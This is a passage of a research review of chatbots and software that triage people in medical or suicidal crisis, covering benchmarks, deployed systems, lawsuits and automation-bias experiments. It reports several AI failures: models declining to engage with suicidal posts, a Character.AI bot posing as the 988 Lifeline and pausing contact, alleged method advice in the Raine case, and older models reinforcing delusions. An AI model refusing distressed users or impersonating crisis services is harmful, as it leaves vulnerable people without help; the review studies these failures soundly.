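The two experiments show that the format can change the result a great deal, but in no fixed direction, so no standard correction to the failure rate would show how the chatbot would do at home. The experiments also can't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region, where it wasn't available. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in their unaltered form. Four answers are very few, but this suggests that the added details, such as remarks that minimised the symptoms, may have caused many of its errors.

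The banner is a separate matter. An argument about letters and sentences can't explain why a warning that should appear automatically was often missing.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model that gives the wrong letter but the right sentence presumably has the relevant knowledge. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for that knowledge inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 60 cases and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity alone whether a case might need emergency care.

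While a model was processing the case, the classifier separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The answer format made no significant difference at this stage. When the model was about to produce a letter, the classifier did worse, and the internal features the researchers had linked to medical content were inactive. The researchers concluded that the format has its strongest effect when the model turns what it has read into an answer, but they left open whether it also affects processing they didn't measure.

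This finding needs care because a classifier may extract information from a model that the model itself would never use. The letter format also hurt the smallest model but helped the 12B one, so having models answer in sentences won't always improve their results. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots.

Whether a chatbot lacked the knowledge or failed to use it makes no difference to a patient, but it matters to a developer, who might find a bad output step easier to fix than missing medical knowledge. Even the output step may be hard to fix. The paper cites work by Basu and colleagues, who found a gap of 53 percentage points between what another small model represented internally and what it recommended. They tried four ways of intervening inside the model, and none reliably closed the gap.

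### How bad a missed emergency is

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains the failures differently. Triage requires an estimate of how likely an emergency is and a judgment of how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. A chatbot can estimate the likelihood well and still make bad recommendations because it puts too little weight on missed emergencies.

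Let *p* be the probability that Marian needs emergency care, and suppose that missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The expected harm is *p* × *r* if she stays at home and 1 − *p* if she is referred. Referral is better when *p* × *r* is larger than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. It falls to about 17% if missing an emergency is five times as bad, and to about 9% if it is ten times as bad.

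The researchers took 576 case variants from the ChatGPT Health study, 64 of them emergencies. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They used the two answers to work out which value of *r* best fitted the model's behaviour.

All the models ranked the cases well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each caught at least 94% of emergencies, but they also sent 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients to hospital. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies and had sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to hospital.

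When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Much of the under-triage could therefore come from an unstated bias against over-referral. That bias can't be the full explanation, because ChatGPT Health found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in the original study is no longer available. Stating the ratio doesn't reliably fix under-triage in every model either, since the smallest ones hardly responded to it when they ran without reasoning.

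These were general medical cases, but Weilnhammer's results suggest the same for psychiatry. The fifteen chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. The researchers could improve each chatbot's accuracy by shifting its cutoffs, without losing any emergencies, at least on new messages about the same cases.

If a clinic doesn't state a ratio, the model applies a default. Yamin and colleagues found that this default varied between models, and even between settings of the same model, in ways clinicians couldn't easily have predicted. Someone responsible for patients should therefore choose the ratio, but they can do that once for all patients, so the finding isn't an argument for having a nurse approve each rating. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, though, choosing the ratio wouldn't count as involvement in the decision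 about Marian.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In a triage test, a chatbot only has to give a rating, and one that rates well may still reply poorly to a person who writes to it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) is an October 2026 TIME article about this problem, based on research by the company Scale AI.

For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and a clinician revised and weighted it. A panel of three models then judged replies from 25 models against the checklists. At least one of the judges was also among the 25 models tested.

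The median model earned 71% of the available points. Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 88%, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst with 41%, largely because it often failed to detect that the user was in crisis. The median model met 95% of the criteria for harmless content, 70% for pointing to practical help, and only 46% for calming the situation.

In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one step the clinician wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* made this sound worse by describing the 35% as conversations in which chatbots hadn't directed people to help. Most of those conversations did offer some route to a human. The final reply offered none in 18% of them, or about 6% of all the conversations where the model had fully recognised the crisis.

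A six per cent failure rate is still high for a product with millions of users. This failure also differs from those in triage tests, because the software detects that the person is in danger but leaves them without help. Preventing it would take a rule that requires chatbots to make a referral as well as detect suicidal thoughts, and somebody would have to check the replies.

The results don't show how often the models under-triage or over-triage, because a reply can lose points for not saying that the chatbot isn't a therapist. The median model said this in only 8% of the cases where clinicians wanted it. The ranking of the models also depends partly on how long their replies are.

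Earlier tests found similar weaknesses. In a 2025 test that Moen describes, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. The same year, McBain and colleagues compared chatbots' willingness to answer questions with clinicians' ratings of how risky those questions were. The two matched for questions at the lowest and highest risk, but not for those in between. Companies have since replaced the general-purpose models of that period, so these results are better evidence of where chatbots tend to struggle than of how often they fail today.

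Chatbots now handle the most obvious dangers better. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of chatbots. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that current models almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, and the leading ones now consistently direct users to other people in clear emergencies. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. But the models still often complied when users asked for fiction or role-play about their own deaths, even if the request was clearly personal.

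### Longer conversations

People rarely explain their whole situation in one message. In DistressBench, the models scored 74% on conversations with a single user message and 69% on longer ones, which nearly always had three. The researchers fixed these messages in advance, so the user couldn't react to what the chatbot wrote. They don't claim to know why the scores fell.

Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the company Mpathic tested six models on them. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble with risk that was subtle or built up slowly. Marian's remark about her sister is this kind of subtle sign.

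In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested how one open model, OLMo-2-32b, responded as a client's suicide risk grew. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients. Each client sent seven messages, each adding one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. After every reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific contact and invited the client to keep talking.

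As the risk factors added up, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. It also often failed to acknowledge the risk the client had just described. This matters for the last of Marian's five decisions, when to end the contact, because a 988 counsellor who hears of more danger has more reason to stay on the line.

The study can't fully separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length, because both grew with every message. A model might offer fewer invitations later in any conversation. The researchers also tested only one model and don't claim that others fail at the same rate.

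Areias and colleagues also tested two models with and without Sword Health's safety layer. Psychologists who didn't know whether the layer was on rated how each model handled signs of risk in simulated conversations. Without the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response was 63% for GPT-5-chat and 28% for Qwen3.5-27B. With it, both rose to about 88%. These estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-5-chat alone could be anywhere from 28% to 86%. Neither model was retrained, so a lack of clear instructions was probably part of the problem.

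### Models that decline to talk

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a message about suicide can look like one. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested eight models on more than 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection they came from. Llama-3.1-8B declined 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini declined 3% to 7%. The other five models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, rarely declined.

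The researchers then examined the internal activity of several models. The pattern that appears when a model refuses an ordinary harmful request also helped predict which people in distress it would turn away. The models seem, at least in part, to treat a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as a request for something forbidden.

When the researchers suppressed the refusal pattern in two models, the models engaged more often, but in several cases their replies became riskier. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts also increased engagement without reliably making the replies safer. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. It told the model how to acknowledge the person, check on their immediate safety and connect them with help.

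Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored all the replies, so the exact rates depend on how accurately it scored them. The comparison still suggests that clinicians can improve thousands of conversations by writing the protocol, without approving individual replies. But a protocol that starts only when software detects danger can't help in the cases the software misses.

### Clinicians on the same cases

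These tests mostly don't measure how often nurses would miss the same emergencies, so they can't show whether a missed emergency rate of 5.5% is better or worse than a nurse's. The fifty clinicians in Weilnhammer's study checked the agreed answers, and two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. The clinicians agreed least on the intermediate levels, where the chatbots also did worst, so some of the chatbots' mistakes there may be on cases without a clear right answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the mistakes, because the chatbots were still least accurate on cases where most clinicians agreed the person should be seen within a week.

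Fraile Navarro's team had a physician check a small set of answers to the ChatGPT Health vignettes. In a closer review of 15 of them, the physician's own choice fell within the range of accepted answers only six times. The physician considered 20 of 23 chatbot replies clinically safe. The researchers deliberately picked difficult cases, and one physician isn't a control group, but these results are a reason not to treat every departure from the answer key as a danger to patients.

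In DistressBench, the clinicians' reference replies earned 99% of the points, well above any chatbot. A language model had drafted those replies from the finished checklists and the clinicians had then revised them, so the score isn't a fair measure of what a clinician would write in practice.

Models did match clinicians at one task, grading. The majority vote of the three models that judged the DistressBench replies agreed with individual clinicians at 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.64. This somewhat overstates the models' performance, because a majority vote evens out individual errors. Grading is also much easier than triage, because the judges had a complete conversation and a list of things to look for, and they could take no action that would hurt anybody.

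Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is triage outside the laboratory, where he believes human clinicians still do better. He may be right, but written cases can't show whether he is. They give the chatbot a full account, so they don't test what a nurse does best, which is getting that account from someone who hasn't offered it. A fairer test would give a nurse and a chatbot the same few lines from Marian, let both ask her questions, and count how often each found out that she was in danger.

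## Deployed systems and case reports

For more than ten years, some services have used software to sort people in distress. None of the services described here lets software alone send police or an ambulance. On crisis lines a person makes that decision, and the main chatbot companies aren't known to send anyone to a suicidal user. However, software alone does decide who gets attention first, and sometimes who gets no attention at all.

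### Crisis Text Line's queue

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. When it started in 2013, counsellors read the waiting messages and picked whoever seemed to need help most, which was slow, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*. An early program searched the opening messages for 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the program moved a texter who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the top of the queue because of one word, but it didn't move up people in immediate danger who used none of the 50 words.

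The next version learned from past conversations which opening words and phrases tended to come before a high-risk rating in the survey that counsellors fill in after each conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, it raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later version, built from neural networks, that identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The charity could then answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

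These are the charity's own figures from the late 2010s. They are decent evidence that the newer software ranked texters better than the word list did. They can't show that faster answers prevented deaths, because nobody compared similar texters with and without the ranking. The 86% measures agreement with counsellors, so if a texter hid the danger from both the software and the counsellor, the low rating would count as correct.

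In an interview with Tri States Public Radio (2020), the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, said that a volunteer with about 30 hours of training talks to the texter while a paid supervisor with a relevant master's degree watches the conversation. If Marian texted the line and the software gave her a low rating, she would wait longer, but a volunteer would still talk to her unless she gave up first, whereas the same rating at her clinic left her message unopened until Monday.

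Leaving a crisis queue unsorted also harms people. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* reports that in 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988) could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts.

People also decide whether to contact emergency services. According to *Text Psychometrics*, a study of the charity's conversations, a counsellor who thinks a texter is at high risk brings in a supervisor. The supervisor may contact local emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't make a safety plan or calm down. In the charity's more recent figures, given in *Interconnected Issue #1*, about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and fewer than 1% of those need emergency services, which works out at fewer than one in 400 conversations overall.

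The 988 network routes people by location rather than risk, which fits its ban on triaging by risk to manage load. As of March 2026, it generally sent calls to a centre near the caller, and texts and chats to a centre matching the person's area code or zip code, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The ban doesn't stop centres from using AI for other work, such as training counsellors, and their practices may differ because they are independently owned. Other helplines, including The Trevor Project and RAINN, have worked with technology companies to add AI, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, which argues that human care should come before efficiency.

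### Messages that software sets aside

CMD-1, a program that does almost the same job as the software at Marian's clinic, reads incoming messages and estimates the probability that each comes from someone in crisis. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* reports 97% sensitivity and specificity, and a fall in response times from over ten hours to ten minutes. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

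Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages come from people in crisis. At those rates, the software flags 97 of them along with 297 others, so staff can reach nearly everyone in danger by reading 394 messages. The other three are among the 9,606 messages that score below the cutoff. Akshay Swaminathan, one of the developers, says clinical teams should choose the cutoff, not the people who build the model. Clinicians would then control how many people in crisis the software misses, but not which ones.

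*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes software that the Australian youth service ReachOut.com uses to label each post on its forum green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators get a to-do list of the amber, red and crisis posts and decide whether to start the escalation procedure. Green, the lowest rating, means that the forum's members can deal with the post, so no moderator has to look at it. If Marian had posted her remark about her sister there and the software had labelled it green, her only safeguard would have been other members, who might have noticed and replied but had not been asked to check.

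### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses prediction to find patients at risk of suicide who haven't written to anybody. Each month, its REACH VET software uses health records to estimate how likely each patient is to die by suicide in the next 30 days, and lists the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator notifies the clinicians of the listed patients, and the clinicians review each patient's treatment and contact the patient. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Pushes VA to Expand AI Use in Suicide Prevention Efforts* (2025) describes the software as a tool that prompts human action and makes no decisions about care.

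That description fits the patients on the list. For the other 99.9%, the software determines that REACH VET won't prompt anyone to review their treatment, although their ordinary care continues. Missing a chance at extra help is much less dangerous than having a request for help ignored.

Clinicians acted on most of the names. In December 2018, they evaluated the care of 87.5% of newly listed patients and tried to contact 85.5%, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). They reached about 71% of those they tried to contact, or roughly 61% of all newly listed patients.

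To estimate whether this helped, McCarthy and colleagues couldn't simply compare patients before and after the software listed them. People often reach the top of the list during a bad spell, for instance after a hospital admission, and many would improve anyway. So the researchers made three comparisons:

1. They measured how each patient's outcomes changed from the six months before listing to the six months after.
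2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cutoff, who were also at high risk but got no REACH VET review.
3. They subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, which they calculated by running the software on records from before the programme existed.

A 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt remained. Listed patients also completed slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and were more likely to get a new safety plan. This design supports a causal claim better than anything Crisis Text Line has published, but it isn't a randomised trial. The groups' trends still differed slightly for most outcomes. The estimated reduction in attempts was only 2% before adjustment for age and sex, so its size depends a good deal on the statistical model.

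REACH VET's effect on deaths is unknown. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to 24 months and found no association between the program and suicide or deaths overall. At 24 months, the result was compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require around 1.4 million patients, about five times as many observations as they had. The lack of an association therefore doesn't show that REACH VET fails to prevent deaths.

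The list also leaves out most of the patients who die. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reconstructed the scores for five months of 2018.

| Outcome within 30 days | Average number per month, all 6.28 million patients | Among the 6,276 on the list | Share of the list | Share of cases not on the list |
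|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98.1% |
| Suicide attempt or death | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The 0.05% looks worse than it is, because only about 180 patients die by suicide in a month. Even if a list of this length included all of them, they would make up less than 3% of it. About one in 19 listed patients attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, which is a good reason to phone everyone on the list. But it would be a serious mistake for a clinician to treat a patient's absence from the list as a sign of safety.

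These results are for the original model, which under-identified women, partly because the historical records came mostly from men. In 2025 the VA introduced REACH VET 2.0. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity. Its developers used 650 predictors and records from more than 7 million veterans, according to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The evaluations of the original model can't show whether the new one does more good.

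### Social media posts

Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts in 2017. According to the company, now called Meta, the software finds worrying posts and puts the most urgent first, and trained reviewers decide whether to show the person support resources or contact emergency services. The company excluded the European Union when it extended the system abroad. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure is a count of interventions and doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many posts the software missed, or how anyone fared afterwards.

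Samurai Labs, a smaller company, uses software to search public posts for signs of suicidal thoughts and send the writers automated private messages offering support, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out*. In 2023 it detected 25,000 such posts on Reddit, and it reports having facilitated 88 rescues and 170 de-escalations, which Crisis Text Line, first responders and others carried out. The company counted these outcomes itself, and nobody knows what would have happened without the messages. Its chief executive, Michael Wroczynski, told the newspaper that "for crisis, we need human operators."

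### How many people tell ChatGPT

Every week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

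OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs, had clinicians review the definitions, and used automated detection to estimate how often the signs appear in real conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. Nobody interviewed the users, so the figure does not measure how many of them a clinician would consider suicidal.

If the detector wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand (0.1%), those false alarms would make up two-thirds of the reported 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but its post gives no error rates for the detector. The 0.15% would also miss people like Marian even if the detector worked perfectly, because her remark about her sister isn't an explicit sign of planning. Her remark might count toward a separate estimate that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or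 implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The same post reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. OpenAI made the update and measured its effect against a standard it wrote itself. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations also found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics as a whole. These results don't measure what happened to the users.

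### Whom the companies tell

Most chatbot users at risk of suicide get an automated response inside the conversation, without a person getting involved. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the main companies' policies in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude shows a crisis banner when a classifier detects suicide or self-harm, and Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources. Meta gives developers who build on its Llama models a safety classifier and lets them decide whether to use it. Some companies may pass cases of imminent danger to human reviewers, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that sent self-harm cases to the police or put the user directly in touch with a person. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, although it might report threats against other people.

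OpenAI has since added an option for adults to name a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact, who must accept the role (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and no details of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts.

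Here a human does decide before anything takes effect, though the post doesn't claim that the reviewers hold a clinical licence. But the reviewers see only what the software flags. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT now also keeps "safety summaries", which help it recognise a pattern of risk across several conversations. The contact feature also works only if the user has already named a contact, and people who hide their distress from everyone close to them may be the least likely to do that.

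### What the deaths and lawsuits establish

A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is, because people rarely report conversations that went well, and many that went badly never come to light.

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa is a fairly clear example of a deployed system failing, though the case didn't involve suicide. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States promoted Tessa in 2023 while closing its staffed helpline. It took the chatbot down within weeks, after users reported getting weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with an eating disorder. Tessa originally gave fixed replies written by specialists, but the company running it later added generative AI. The same problem could arise with triage software if a clinic's staff approved one version and the vendor then changed it.

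Chatbots have also posed as crisis lines. In 2025, The San Francisco Standard tested a user-made character on Character.AI that claimed to be the 988 Lifeline. The character responded with some sympathy to a message about wanting to die, then suggested "a little break" and wrote again several hours later. It paused the contact without finding out whether the person was safe, although a 988 counsellor would have had to ask about immediate danger.

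*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, and that OpenAI put profit before children's safety and failed to warn parents of known dangers. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that is highly critical of OpenAI, reports the complaint's allegation that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

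OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blamed his "misuse" of the product in its court filing and pointed out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice on suicide. OpenAI also says that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he told the chatbot other people had ignored his cries for help, and that it directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The company accuses the family of quoting selectively from the chats. The logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

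The parties' figures could both be right, since software may have flagged hundreds of messages and also recommended a crisis line a hundred times. The parties dispute whether that was enough, and whether the chatbot did harm in the same conversations. The published accounts of the case report no court finding on either point. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, which covers an April 2026 ruling, reports that a California court has combined a dozen or more claims against OpenAI. It isn't clear whether the Raines' suit is among them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of these claims, from its consumer app in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

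Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at the age of 29. There is no lawsuit over her death. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. She told it about her suicidal thoughts, and it advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact 988. NPR couldn't establish whether she followed this advice. She had a human therapist, who didn't know that she was suicidal.

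Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in someone and might still be alive. She may be right, but the log can't show what Rottenberg would have done otherwise, and many people hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed. The log does show that ChatGPT detected the danger and gave the referral that the new chatbot laws require, but no human who could help her found out.

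Another family says the main failure was that OpenAI alerted no one. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegations, made in a new lawsuit, that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI told neither his parents nor the authorities.

### People who prefer a chatbot

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh, cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said that it had helped them avoid suicide. A user of Earkick, a mental health app, wrote in a company questionnaire that its main benefit was "not taking my life". This evidence has the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody can observe what these people would have done without the software.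 The Replika study also covered only people who used the app, and could not include anyone who had died. But anyone who takes Reiley's account seriously as a warning should take these accounts seriously too.

People turn to chatbots partly because a chatbot won't send the police. Valerie Black, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Francisco, also thinks that hotline closures are driving people to AI. One Californian support line that received 30,000 calls a month expected to answer only a fifth of them after losing most of its state funding, so for some callers the alternative to a chatbot is no answer.

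Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, argue that heavier liability would make this worse. If a company can be sued over any conversation that comes before a suicide, its safest course is to show the 988 number at the first hint of distress or end the conversation. People who already know about 988 may feel dismissed and stop talking. The company also has less reason to invest in better detection, since the research could expose it to more claims. Miers and Yeh suggest legislators consider shielding developers from some lawsuits, as the federal law Section 230 shields websites from claims over what their users post.

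OpenAI's conduct since the Raine lawsuit partly supports them. The company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, the kind of retreat they predict. But it also improved ChatGPT's replies, extended its alerts to adults and assigned trained people to handle them, so legal and public pressure can also produce better safeguards. A full liability shield would remove much of that pressure. A narrower one could protect a company that follows a tested crisis protocol but leave it liable when it ignores its own warnings.

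### When help arrives uninvited

Crisis Text Line describes a texter who said they had already attempted suicide. The software moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within the hour.

Involuntary hospitalisation can also do harm, and the fear of it leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz note that someone a service labels high-risk may suffer in the mental health system after the acute distress has passed. Economists have tried to measure the harm of hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a patient. Among patients whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would not, hospitalisation roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months. The result doesn't apply to people whom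 every doctor would admit, but a risk score is most likely to change the decision in borderline cases.

A rule that made chatbot companies report every detected crisis to the authorities would address the Habib family's complaint but work against people who fear the police. Based on OpenAI's estimate, it would produce about 1.35 million reports a week worldwide, an unknown share of them false. Crisis Text Line's counsellors, who can ask the person questions first, need emergency services in fewer than 1% of their conversations about suicidal thoughts.

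## Experiments on people who review AI advice

A law that requires a nurse to approve the software's ratings assumes she will notice when one is wrong. Researchers can test that assumption by giving people wrong advice on purpose and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, can take two forms. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a psychologist makes a commission error if she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error if she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her.

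The nurse makes a commission error if she reads Marian's remark about her sister and still approves a "low" rating, and an omission error if she never opens the message because no alert appeared. Most of the experiments test for commission errors, but omission errors are the greater danger in a clinic that reads only flagged messages.

### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing crisis triage. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight invented summaries of calls to a crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was white or African-American,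 and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

Participants without AI advice showed no detectable bias. Others got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended a response outright, the clinicians' odds of choosing the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for other men. The advice affected non-experts about as much, so clinical training gave little protection. This result weakens the case for requiring a licence to review such advice.

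The bias disappeared when the same model only flagged calls for a risk of violence and let the participant decide how to respond. A clinic could copy this by having its software show the nurse "not sleeping, says her sister would be better off without her" instead of "routine appointment".

The experiment has limits. The summaries stated race openly, which may have put participants on their guard, and the model was GPT-2, which is now very old. The estimates for clinicians are imprecise, since the true odds ratio for African-American men could be anywhere from 1.06 to 2.25. The researchers measured unequal treatment, not how often people sent the wrong kind of help.

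### Wrong advice to trained people

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but even very experienced people can become much less accurate when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, every group rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict how accurate radiologists would be with a real product.

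Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the ChatGPT suggestions shown to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The EU's AI Act and the British regulator's draft both ask for a trained reviewer, but a clinic can't assume that a trained reviewer will be reliable.

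There is less evidence from mental health. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40% when it suggested the wrong one. Part of this gap may exist because the cases that software gets wrong are harder for everyone. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), an experiment on mental health triage, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. If the nurse already suspects that Marian is in danger, she is therefore less likely to accept a low rating, but if she has taken the message for ordinary tiredness, a low rating will make her more confident in her mistake.

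People can also give AI advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists underweighted them. A nurse who distrusts the software may therefore ignore a correct warning about Marian.

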